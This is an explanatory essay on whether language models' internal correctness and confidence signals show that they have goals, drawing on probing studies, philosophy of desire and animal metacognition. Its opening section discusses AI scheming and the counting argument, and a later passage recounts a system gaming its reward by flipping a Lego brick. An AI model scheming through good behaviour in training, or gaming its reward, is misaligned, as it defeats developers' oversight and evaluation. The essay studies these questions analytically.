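# Whether a language model's internal signals of correctness and confidence are evidence that it has goals

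## Goals, confidence and the argument about scheming

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Researchers can use signals inside the model as it works to predict whether its answer will be right or its task will succeed. Some of the model's behaviour depends on those signals, such as whether it answers or abstains and whether it keeps or changes an answer. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether this shows only that the model keeps track of its own performance, or also that it has goals, meaning outcomes that it works towards. The question matters for AI safety because a model can scheme only if it has goals of its own. Scheming means behaving well in training or testing as a means to later ends that the developers did not intend.

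Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, asked several models for the birth years of notable people. Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, answered 1972 for the wrestler Yokozuna, who was born in 1966. The researchers could compute a score from the model's internal activity before it produced any part of its answer, and low scores went along with wrong answers. The model answered 1972 even though the score for this question was among the lowest of all the questions it got wrong.

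An internal signal that predicts whether a model's answer is correct does not, on the face of it, show that the model wanted to be right, or that it wanted anything. A falling barometer predicts rain but has no preference about the weather. However, some correctness signals affect what happens next, which a barometer does not, so the comparison needs checking.

### Reading a signal and showing that the model uses it

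A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, and these lists are the model's internal activity. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, and each list holds 5,376 numbers. To read a property from a list, researchers train a probe, a small, separate classifier that takes the list as input.

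The probe in the Yokozuna case is about as simple as a probe can be. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues put general trivia questions to the model, recorded its activity at the last token of each question, and sorted the recordings by whether the answer turned out right or wrong. They averaged each pile, which gave two points, μ_true and μ_false, and took the difference between them, w = μ_true − μ_false, as the direction of correctness. A new question with activity h then gets the score

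(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means that the activity lies on the side of the questions that the model tends to get right.

The researchers then applied this direction, learned on trivia, to the birth-year questions. For Mistral 7B it reached an AUROC of 0.76. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's stated confidence, given as a percentage, reached about 0.63 on the same questions. The probe also made clear mistakes, giving a high score to the question about A. A. Milne, where the model's answer was ten years off, and a low score to the question about the British actor Jim Carter, where the model's answer was right. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports similar success using activity from slightly later, at the first token of the answer,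 which predicts correctness with about 75% accuracy.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Researchers train the probe on labels they supply, so it may have learned a pattern that plays no part in producing the answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes an example from Gekhman and colleagues, who found that a model can rank the correct answer highest internally and still systematically fail to give it.

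To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to intervene on it. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the model's activity while it runs and watch how its behaviour changes. If the direction carries confidence, subtracting it should produce more "I don't know" replies. In patching, they copy activity from one run into another. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, used patching on Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model its own answer to a trivia question and asked whether the answer was correct. Replacing the numbers that represent the answer's tokens with averages nearly eliminated the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its d′, a measure of that ability where zero means none, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activity only at the line break directly after the answer, about halfway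 up the network, recovered roughly 74% of the ability.

A probe could also predict whether the model would accept its answer from the tokens after the line break, but restoring the activity there did not recover the model's behavior at any layer. The probe results for these tokens look much like those for the line break, and only the intervention distinguishes them. However, an intervention can miss a signal the model uses if the same information is available elsewhere. Erasing the activity at the line break alone did no harm, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

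A good AUROC is not enough to show that a signal drives behaviour. Even a signal that does drive behaviour may still be only an estimate that other parts of the system use. The argument about scheming explains why anyone would hope to find more in it than that.

### The counting argument

The standard treatment is Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). Carlsmith's definition is somewhat narrower than the one above: a schemer aims at high reward in training specifically in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. ("Reward" stands for whatever feedback the training process uses to adjust the model.) For a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and comes out of ordinary training methods, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%. A good part of that figure rests on the counting argument, which has three steps:

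1. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal in order to get high reward.
2. A schemer can get high reward with almost any long-term goal, so there are more possible schemers with high reward than possible non-schemers.
3. Other things equal, then, training should be expected to select a schemer.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, the model has to value gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness. As long as it sees that collecting coins now will help it get paperclips later, it collects coins as diligently as a non-schemer.

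Carlsmith does not fully trust the last step. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is weak evidence of where Bob ate, because he may prefer Mexican food. Training may likewise favour one class of model over another, regardless of how many models each contains. Carlsmith therefore relies more on a "hazy" version of the argument, which holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

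Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. Their main argument is a parody about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of a hundred million possible pairs. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong sums elsewhere. Such networks learn to add in practice, although counting the functions would imply that they should memorise their examples and fail on everything new. Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to infer that outcomes are more probable because they are more numerous. This inference relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns all outcomes the same probability when there is no reason to favour some of them.

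That principle gives different results depending on what one chooses to count, as *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Nothing in the question favours any of these methods. The essay still gives counting arguments some weight as evidence, though less the further they are from how training works, whereas Belrose and Pope give them none.

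One way to justify counting goals but not behaviours is to argue that a model's goals explain its behaviour. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed that the principle of indifference applies only to whatever is explanatorily basic. If X explains Y, we should spread probability evenly over the possibilities for X and derive the probabilities for Y from them. Carlsmith describes a picture, which he attributes to some analyses of scheming, in which a model has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", so changing the goal in the slot makes the same engine pursue a different end. He also takes seriously the alternative that a model's goals are a tangle of heuristics and impulses. If the goal-slot picture is right, the principle applies to goals, and the parody about addition fails because it counts behaviours.

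Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are real internal causes that explain how a system behaves. They hold the opposing view, goal reductionism, on which talk of goals sorts and summarises patterns in behaviour and does not name a separate inner cause. On their account, training gives a model a large collection of heuristics that different contexts trigger, and people may then find it convenient to describe the result as the pursuit of something. They use an imagined hospital planner to argue that even an internal score that a system explicitly optimises need not be its goal. If reductionism is right, counting goals means counting descriptions of behaviour, and the counting argument is no stronger than its parody. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

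Steven Byrnes disputed the parody in a reply beneath the essay, arguing that counting and simplicity go together. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so a proper count predicts that networks will generalise. He argued that goals are different because a sufficiently capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so good performance does not narrow down the possible goals. This is a serious answer to the parody, and it repairs the counting. But Byrnes explains it by imagining a specification that reads "The goal is" followed by random bits, which explicitly gives the model a goal slot, so his argument still depends on goal realism.

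Good behaviour in training cannot settle whether goal realism is true of a given model, because a schemer and a well-meaning model are assumed to behave alike during training. Evidence from inside the network therefore seems necessary, and correctness signals are an obvious candidate.

### Monitoring, control and direction of fit

Psychologists have long studied signals of this kind in people as part of metacognition, which is monitoring one's own cognitive performance and using the result to regulate it. The classic framework comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divide cognition into an object level, where remembering and reasoning happen, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta-level, while control lets the meta-level start, continue, change or stop object-level processes. Nelson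 and Narens insist that monitoring and control are logically independent, and describe a "spylike" mechanism that monitors a system without controlling it.

Nelson and Narens give the example of a student preparing for an exam. The student first decides how well each item has to be learned, which they call the norm of study. While studying, the student judges how well they have learned the item, compares that judgment with the norm, and continues until the judgment reaches the norm. The judgment can be badly wrong. In one of their experiments, they told people to keep studying until they were sure of perfect recall, but those people then recalled only 49% of the items.

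A judgment of confidence is different from the norm that sets how much confidence is enough, and this difference matters for the question about goals. Two students can have the same sense of how well they know a list of dates, yet one stops because a pass is enough while the other carries on. Measuring that sense would not reveal which student was which. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, describes the meta-level as steering mental processes towards one's own goals, which assumes that one has goals. That assumption is harmless for a person, but whether a language model has goals is the point in dispute, and using the same vocabulary can easily presuppose the answer. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) also found no consensus on what "metacognition" means for language models, and conflicting results on how far models have the capacity at all.

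Philosophers describe a related difference as one of direction of fit, usually illustrated with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. As Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), the two lists may contain the same words, but when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

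A belief is like a detective's list of what a shopper buys, and a desire is like the shopper's own list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true or false depending on how the world is, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied depending on whether the world comes to be as desired. States that serve to track how things are, such as beliefs, are called epistemic, and states that serve to bring something about, such as desires, are called conative. The distinction is useful but less secure than the shopping example suggests. Sobel and Copp quote Mark Platts's well-known formula that beliefs should change to fit the world and the world should change to fit desires, but they note that Platts does not endorse it, and they raise problems for attempts to make the idea precise.

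Even in rough form, this test supports the provisional conclusion that the signal in the birth-year examples is epistemic. The model gave the right year for Jim Carter, but the score was low. If the score represents anything, it was wrong and should have been higher. A desire to answer correctly would have been satisfied in that case. In the case of Yokozuna, where the model answered incorrectly, such a desire would have been frustrated but not mistaken.

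Yet a goal realist, who holds that real causes inside a system explain what it does, might see a correctness signal as evidence of a goal. The signal is a real state inside the model, and researchers can name its place and layer. It sorts answers into better and worse, somewhat as a goal sorts outcomes. In Gemma, activity that carries such a signal also helps determine whether the model accepts its own answer, as one would expect of a motive if motives are causes. But rating its own performance is different from ranking outcomes in the world, and this evidence doesn't show that the model does the latter.

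How much that omission matters depends on one's view of goals. One view is that correctness signals only estimate success, however much behaviour depends on them, and that evidence that a model wants something has to come from elsewhere. A second view is that monitoring already involves motivation, because a state that registers an error and prompts its correction does part of what a desire does. If so, the two lists cannot be neatly separated for such signals. A third, reductionist view is that goals are patterns in behaviour, so no internal signal, of correctness or of anything else, could settle whether a model has them.

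## The view that correctness signals only track success

If correctness signals only track success, they are forecasts. A forecast affects what a system does only when combined with a goal, and the same forecast can serve opposite goals equally well.

### Two students with the same confidence

Suppose that Ana and Ben face the same multiple-choice question. Both think B has a 90% chance of being right, A 6%, D 3% and C 1%. Ana wants to pass the exam, so she writes B. Ben wants to fail, because he hopes to leave a class he dislikes, so he writes C. Ben needs these estimates as much as Ana does, because they let him pick an option with a 99% chance of being wrong, whereas a random choice would have only a 75% chance.

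Carla's case keeps the want the same and changes the confidence. She wants to pass, as Ana does, but she has misremembered the lesson and is 90% sure that the answer is C. She writes C, the same answer as Ben.

Let p be a student's confidence that a given option is right, and let u be how much more the student values a right answer than a wrong one. On average, writing that option is worth p × u more than writing an answer that is sure to be wrong. If u is positive, the best option is the one with the highest p, and if u is negative, it is the one with the lowest. Ana and Ben have the same p for every option, but u is +1 for Ana and −1 for Ben. Carla has the same u as Ana but different p's.

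Neither confidence nor desire therefore determines the other. They may still be correlated, as when hope makes people overconfident, but that has to be checked case by case. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) makes a related distinction by examining ChatGPT's internal representations and its dispositions to act separately.

A perfect probe for confidence would give the same reading for Ana and Ben. But it would help distinguish Ben from Carla, because only Ben wrote an answer he thought was almost certainly wrong. So a confidence reading can be useful evidence about wants when an observer combines it with behaviour.

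### The onlooker

All three students want something, so the example doesn't show whether a forecast of success requires a want. But an invigilator who knows the subject and Ana's record could walk past her desk and be 90% sure that her answer is right. The invigilator would have the same forecast as Ana and need not care whether she passes.

The invigilator does need a standard, because an answer is a success only relative to one. If a misprint in the answer key lists C, the invigilator should lower the forecast that Ana will get the mark, though nothing about Ana has changed. The invigilator could also forecast whether Ben's plan to fail will work, or whether the examiner will be able to read Carla's handwriting. The invigilator has to understand the standard behind each forecast but doesn't have to share it.

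*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found that knowledge of the subject and a record of past answers helped a model predict correctness more than whether the answers were its own. The researchers wanted calibrated confidence, where answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. They trained Meta's Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model from Alibaba, reached 78.2% when trained to predict Llama's correctness. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, which the researchers attributed to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. A much smaller Qwen model, trained on the records of eight models, beat Llama3-70B's own stated confidence by 2.4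 percentage points.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that a model's own internal activity sometimes predicts whether it will answer correctly slightly better than another model's activity does. They trained probes on both kinds of activity, and over full test sets the two did about equally well. But similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions (they agreed on about 80% of the factual ones and 75% of the mathematical ones), so a signal that predicts one model's success also tends to predict the other's. The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions on which one model succeeded and the other failed. Probes on a model's own activity had an advantage on the factual questions, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, but had no advantage on the mathematical ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*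 (2026) also reports an advantage for self-knowledge. A model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even when the other models were stronger.

These results show a limit on how closely an outsider can match a model's forecast in practice, but they don't show that the model wants what it forecasts. A person about to sneeze knows it before anyone else in the room does, and would usually prefer not to sneeze. An outsider can also use the model's internal signal. A researcher who reads a probe on Mistral's activity has access to that signal, and may not care whether Mistral gets a wrestler's birth year right.

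A discussion of the experiment *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggests that when a model reports how much it likes a task, it may in effect be predicting how well it will do, even though the report sounds like a want.

An invigilator only watches, but Gemma's signal helps determine whether the model accepts its own answer, and this is where the comparison is weakest. The difference need not matter. Ana and Ben both act on their forecasts, but in opposite directions, so knowing that a system uses a forecast is not enough to tell what it uses the forecast for. This reply assumes that the forecast and the push to act are separate states, which is doubtful for some human feelings, such as unease about a mistake.

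### Correct outputs and outputs chosen for their effects

If forecasts do not give a system goals, something else must. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks for it in the system's history, specifically in the difference between two training methods.

In supervised learning, the system gets an input, produces an output and receives the correct output for comparison. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It assigns a probability to every category, and training then adjusts its weights to make the right label more likely next time. Its answer has no effect on which image comes next. After training, AlexNet might give a picture a 90% probability of showing a panda. This is confidence in much the same sense as Ana's, but on Butlin's account AlexNet performs a function without pursuing a goal.

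In reinforcement learning, the system receives a numerical reward instead of the correct answer, and its outputs affect the situations it meets later. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it corrects the estimate in the direction of the error

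R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose one move in a game scores 1 point and ends the game. Another scores nothing but opens a door, and the next move scores 10 and ends the game. Let all estimates start at zero, let γ be 0.9, and let each correction remove the whole error. The first time the system goes through the door and scores, its estimate for the scoring move rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, the error for that move is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 9. The estimate for the quick point is only 1, so the system now opens the door.

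An agent opens a door because of what opening it leads to. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and makes it the test of agency. An agent's outputs must come from a learning process that uses information about how outputs change later inputs and tends to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Something can have a function without being an agent, as a heart does. A heart can pump well or badly because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped.

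DQN's estimates are forecasts and can be wrong. The rule of always taking the action with the highest estimate is what directs DQN towards a high score. A program that used the same finished estimates but always took the action with the lowest one would play badly, as Ben does with his. The same applies to state value, the expected final reward from a given point onward, which researchers have also measured in language models.

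Language models go through both kinds of training, so the distinction does not classify them neatly. They are first trained to predict the next token of existing text. The text supplies the correct answer, and the model's prediction does not change what comes next. Butlin concludes that models with only this training are not agents, even though in use each word they produce becomes part of their next input. If someone recorded every move of a reinforcement learner and used supervised learning to train a second system to reproduce them perfectly, the copy would not be an agent in Butlin's view, because its training took no account of what the moves lead to. A language model that has learned from the writing of people with goals resembles this copy. Anyone who thinks that goals are patterns in behaviour will reject this part of the argument, because it implies that two systems can behave identically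 when only one of them is an agent.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the older form, which trains a model on people's preferences between responses, as a single-step problem in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets a score. Butlin holds that systems that learn one-step choices, such as which of several slot machines pays best, are generally not agents, because their choices do not change the situation they face. A chatbot trained on preferences is such a system if a whole response counts as one action, but not if each token does, because each token changes the input for the next and the score comes only at the end. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin (2024) later accepted these chatbots as agents if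 each token counts as an action, with the qualification that their training covers single prompts and not whole conversations.

The case is clearer for models trained with more recent methods. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a set-up in which a model alternates between producing outputs, such as calls to a search tool, and receiving responses from the environment. The model gets a single reward when the whole interaction ends. A search gets no reward of its own, so training can favour it only for what it makes possible later. A model trained this way meets Butlin's test, and still meets it after training ends, because the test concerns how the model came to produce its outputs.

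Butlin's argument supports the claim that correctness signals are poor evidence about whether language models have goals, but it does not show that the models have none. Systems on both sides of Butlin's line between having goals and lacking them can contain accurate estimates of their own success, as AlexNet and DQN do, so finding such an estimate does not show whether a system has goals.

The account also uses "goal" in a minimal sense, and Butlin says that it does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A later article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), attributes something closer to that, action for reasons, only to systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead. The essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* objects to calling the products of reinforcement learning "agents" because, it argues, the word assumes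 what needs to be shown. It recommends the neutral term "policy". Butlin does argue for using the word "agent", but the argument starts from how a system learned and does not identify anything in the trained network that would count as the goal.

### What chatbots want, according to Frankish

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, uses a generous test to decide which desires a chatbot has. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Frankish counts a system as having a belief or desire if attributing it to the system lets us make predictions we could not feasibly make otherwise, even if nothing inside the system corresponds to it.

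By this test chatbots have beliefs in abundance. Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married, and it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. It then answered correctly when asked where the bride was that day, and where a reader called Sally should go to see the town of her favourite author's wedding. Frankish argues that one could predict these replies only by crediting ChatGPT with a belief about the wedding. (In another trial it named Paris.)

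Dennett's method credits a system with the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish can find no need that a language model would meet by informing or warning anyone. Similarly, a chess computer does not play for the thrill of competition, and the simplest way to explain its moves is to credit it with a desire to play chess. Frankish likewise credits chatbots with one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by human standards, which includes being truthful and relevant. On this account, training on human feedback makes the model better at the game.

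Frankish concludes in this chapter that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk on whether machines can really care about anything, credits the phrase to him. Frankish grants the models one goal in the preceding sentence, so "bankrupt" exaggerates somewhat, and out of context the phrase suggests that chatbots want nothing.

Truthfulness is among the rules of the chat game, so if Frankish is right that a chatbot's one goal is to play that game, it wants to give true answers as a means of playing well. A correctness signal then predicts success at something the chatbot wants. However, Frankish infers the desire by asking what best predicts the chatbot's replies, without using the signal. In his explanation of the Balzac answer, the estimate that Berdychiv is a good move counts as a belief, separate from the desire to play.

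The claim that there is only one desire is now less convincing. Frankish attributes more desires to people because their talk is part of a large web of other behaviour, which the chat game would not predict. Models that search, run programs and operate software now show some behaviour of that kind too. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language models equipped with memory and a list of goals plausibly have desires on most leading theories of mind. Butlin accepts that many such systems are agents but doubts that they have desires, citing Warren Quinn's example of a man whose state of mind makes him turn on radios although he sees nothing good in doing so. Both sides argue from how goals guide a system's behaviour and how it acquired them, not from its estimates of success.

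### Where the standard of success comes from

A good objection to treating correctness signals as mere forecasts is that success, unlike rain, exists only relative to some standard. A model that has a signal of success therefore seems to have to contain that standard too, and a standard that a system applies to its own outputs looks very much like a goal.

The simplest reply about probes is that the experimenter supplies the standard of correctness. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues sorted Mistral's activity by whether its answers were right, and Xiao and colleagues had a separate model with access to the right answers grade the responses. If wrong answers were labeled as successes instead, the direction of correctness w would become −w, every score would change sign, and the probe would pick out wrong answers exactly as well as it had picked out right ones. The model would be unchanged, and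 nothing in the calculation would show that it prefers either end.

In other experiments, the prompt supplies the standard. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma whether its answer was correct, so Gemma could judge by that standard without already preferring correct answers. Frankish notes that instructions can also change the rules of the chat game, for instance by asking for fiction. If a model is asked for a false birth year and gives one, it has done what the prompt asked, though its answer would be wrong in a trivia quiz. If a signal followed whichever standard the prompt named, that standard would come from the prompt rather than from the model.

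Even when no prompt specifies a standard of correctness, the task that developers trained the model to do can provide one. In Butlin's example, a heart can fail at pumping without wanting to pump. Similarly, part of a network could have the function of detecting errors, and do it badly, without the network wanting to be right.

The reply that "correctness" is only the researchers' label fails once the signal affects what the model does. Labels explain why researchers call a direction "correctness", but the model would behave the same if no one had trained the probe. Suppose a model withholds doubtful answers although nobody has asked it to. Something in the model then connects low confidence with withholding rather than with answering, and also sets how much confidence is enough to answer. Neither the researchers' labels nor an instruction explains that connection. Training may explain it,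 and after purely supervised training one can still call the connection a function.

The view that correctness signals only track success is much weaker for a model trained by reinforcement learning over whole episodes. On Butlin's account, such a model has a goal, and the task's having supplied the standard of success only explains where that goal came from. Similarly, a student's wish to pass an exam is still her own even if she got it from her parents.

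Sometimes the standard does not match what anyone wanted. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes an experiment by Popov and colleagues (2017), who tried to train a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. An accurate estimate of reward inside that system would be high for an upturned brick, even though the researchers considered that a failure, because their reward rule set the standard. The system's handling of the bricks is some evidence that it was working towards upturned ones. The estimate adds little to that evidence, because a program that had only learned to score videos of the attempts could contain the same estimate without moving any bricks.

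## The view that monitoring already involves motivation

In the example of Ana and Ben, a forecast of success and a push to act were separate states, which different people can combine in different ways. That separation makes sense when the forecast is a number such as 90%, but people seldom monitor themselves with numbers. Someone who is asked for the capital of Australia may fail to name it and still feel sure that she knows it. The feeling predicts that the name will come, and it also keeps her trying. If the prediction and the push are one state, anything that evaluates its own performance in this way is already motivated to act.

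### Proust on the feeling of knowing

The philosopher Joëlle Proust defends a view of this kind. In *What kind of information do feelings express?*, Proust treats every feeling as a response to an affordance, meaning an opportunity or threat as the creature senses it. All feelings share a structure, which the table shows for two cases. Proust puts intensity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the values in the table are only examples.

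| Element | Fear at the sight of a snake | Feeling that one knows a name |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance | something to get away from | a memory within reach |
| Place | here | usually none |
| Time | now | soon |
| Valence | unpleasant | pleasant |
| Intensity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Motivation to act | strong, to back away | moderate, to go on searching |

Valence is how good or bad the feeling is. Bodily changes, such as a pleasant loosening of the muscles or a tightening of the gut, carry the valence and the intensity. The strength of the motivation depends on valence, intensity, and the creature's mood and physical condition.

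*Are metacognitive feelings sensitive to beliefs and inferences?* applies the structure to feelings about one's own thinking. The muscle that produces a smile becomes more active when people process something easily, and a muscle involved in frowning becomes more active when processing is harder. A strong sense that a memory is within reach motivates a person to keep searching for it, and a weak one motivates her to give up. The place element is mostly absent because the opportunity lies in the person's own memory, but it can return when someone senses that a noisy room is a bad place to concentrate.

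Proust calls the format evaluative because it represents how good or bad something is, and to what degree. She also calls it non-conceptual. She argues that the feeling of knowing something does not contain the concept of knowledge, even though we use that concept to describe it. Monkeys can judge whether they will remember something, apparently without any concept of memory. A person who feels that they know the capital of Australia but cannot recall the word "Canberra" cannot be checking that word to see whether it is right. Koriat's research indicates that the feeling draws on properties of the recall process, such as how familiar the question is and how quickly fragments of an answer come to mind.

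An experiment by Nussinson and Koriat suggests that beliefs do not easily change such feelings. People rated how hard anagrams would be for others to solve, and judged them easier when the solutions were shown. After the researchers explained this bias, people corrected their ratings. But the bias returned when they had to say quickly which of two anagrams others would find harder, because the explanation had changed their judgment but not the feeling behind it.

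If Proust is right, the direction-of-fit test becomes harder to apply. By that test, the score in the birth-year experiment looked epistemic, because a low score for a right answer was a mistake. Proust holds that a feeling, in its own format, does not misrepresent anything, because it does not attribute a property to an object. A person who has backed away from a piece of wood can say that she took it for a snake, but she is then using concepts to redescribe her fear. A similar doubt applies to a probe's score, because its meaning comes from the researchers' labels. The score can be mistaken under those labels, but this does not show what role the underlying activity has in the model. The possibility of error is therefore no longer an argument against motivation in the model. Proust's view does not provide an argument for motivation there either, because it depends on valence and bodily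 change, which a probe for correctness does not measure.

Some psychologists deny that feelings about one's own thinking have a fixed valence, even in people. In *Are all feelings affective?*, Proust answers with a proposal from Carver and Scheier, which Proust calls untested. They propose that a feeling reflects how fast someone is approaching a goal compared with how fast they expected to. A beginner who improves faster than expected may feel better than an expert who progresses steadily, though the expert is closer to the goal. When progress matches expectations, the valence is faint, which would explain why ordinary confidence seems emotionally neutral. However, the proposal assumes that the person already has a goal.

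### Representations that describe and direct

The philosopher Ruth Millikan called representations that describe and direct at once "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A standard example is a honey-bee's dance, which indicates where food is and sends other bees there, presumably without a bee first forming a belief about the place and then consulting a separate desire. A feeling of knowing might work in the same way, with a content something like "within reach, keep going". It would then both record how things are, like the detective's list in the shopping example, and guide action, like the shopper's.

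In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) resists this description even for plain emotions. He holds that when someone meets a bear, her appraisal of the danger produces an impulse to run and also makes the bear's approach seem bad, and that neither effect initially produces the other. The two also appear to depend on different parts of the brain. The valence only represents how good or bad something is for the creature. People look at road accidents even though the sight is horrible, which would be odd if the unpleasantness were an instruction to have less of the experience.

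Carruthers argues against the theory that valence is a command about one's own experience, which is not Proust's theory. But if the argument is right, a feeling has parts that could in principle occur separately. This does not quite restore the view that confidence is a neutral forecast, because Carruthers also thinks that people making intuitive decisions compare the valence of the options and generally take the highest. A system whose confidence had valence would therefore already be rating something as good, even without an urge.

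In ordinary life, too, the same feeling does not always push people the same way. People tend to judge a sentence true if it is easy to read. But they can set this feeling of ease aside if told it is irrelevant, and they can learn to go by difficulty instead if badly written sentences keep turning out to be true. Psychologists such as Whittlesea and Williams conclude that the basic signal does not push a person in any particular direction until she interprets it in light of her goals and surroundings. Their example is a shop clerk whose face produces only recognition in the shop. At a bus stop, the same face is unexpectedly easy to process, which produces a strong feeling of familiarity and an urge to work out who it is.

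Proust replies that monkeys and small children respond to ease of processing without any theory of what it means, and that the feeling persists when a person discounts it, as the anagrams show. This is a good reason to think that interpretation does not create the feeling. In replying this way, Proust also concedes that what a person does with the feeling depends partly on something other than the feeling itself.

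The part of Proust's account that is easiest to doubt is the claim that such feelings belong to a distinct and primitive system with its own inputs. Ease and familiarity are evidence about whether one knows something, so a general capacity for weighing evidence could use them along with other evidence. One can reject the separate system and still accept that the feelings are a non-conceptual form of metacognition.

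### Risk and curiosity in animals

Experiments on monkeys provide much of the evidence that monitoring does not need concepts. In a typical experiment, a macaque has to choose the longer of two lines. It gets a reward if it is right and a time-out if it is wrong, but it can also touch a symbol to skip to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the lines become harder to tell apart, and many researchers infer that the monkeys sense their own uncertainty.

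In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue that the monkeys need only sense a risk. Faced with two nearly equal lines, the monkey foresees that either choice will probably lead to a time-out, dislikes the prospect, and finds the skip symbol more attractive. None of these states is about the monkey's own mind. They insist that a metacognitive process must represent other cognitive processes and not merely control them. Attention, for example, controls perception but isn't considered metacognition.

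A small calculation shows how the risk account works. Let a reward be worth 1, a time-out −0.5 and a skip 0. If the monkey has probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

on average, so it should skip only when p is below 1/3. With two options even a blind guess has p = 0.5, and answering pays. With six options a guess has p of about 0.17, and skipping pays. Capuchin monkeys behaved much like this. They made no good use of the skip symbol with two options, which some researchers took as a sign that capuchins lack metacognition, but they began to use it well when the task had six. Carruthers had earlier suggested, with Ritchie, that capuchins are simply less sensitive to risk than macaques.

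Carruthers and Williams also describe a study in which Nicholson and colleagues gave human adults both a skipping task modelled on the monkeys' and a task in which they rated their confidence. If both tasks drew on one ability to monitor oneself, people who were good at one should have been good at the other, but the correlation was nearly zero. Autistic adults did as well as the others at skipping but worse at rating their confidence. Carruthers and Williams admit that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition, though they see little reason to believe it.

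They attribute searching to a drive like curiosity. A monkey that has not seen which of two containers holds the food looks inside before choosing. On their account, the monkey is in a motivating state whose content is the question *where the food is*, and the state lasts until the monkey has an answer. It does not have to think "I don't know". This drive is not just hunger. Pigeons and monkeys will accept a smaller reward to learn a few seconds early whether a reward is coming, even though they cannot use the information to change anything.

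Carruthers and Williams deny that the animals have metacognition, but not that they have motivation. Their account of skipping still supports the separation of monitoring from motivation that Proust rejects, because it treats the estimate of risk as distinct from the liking for food and dislike of time-outs. A monkey that enjoyed time-outs could use the same estimate to get more of them, as Ben uses his to fail.

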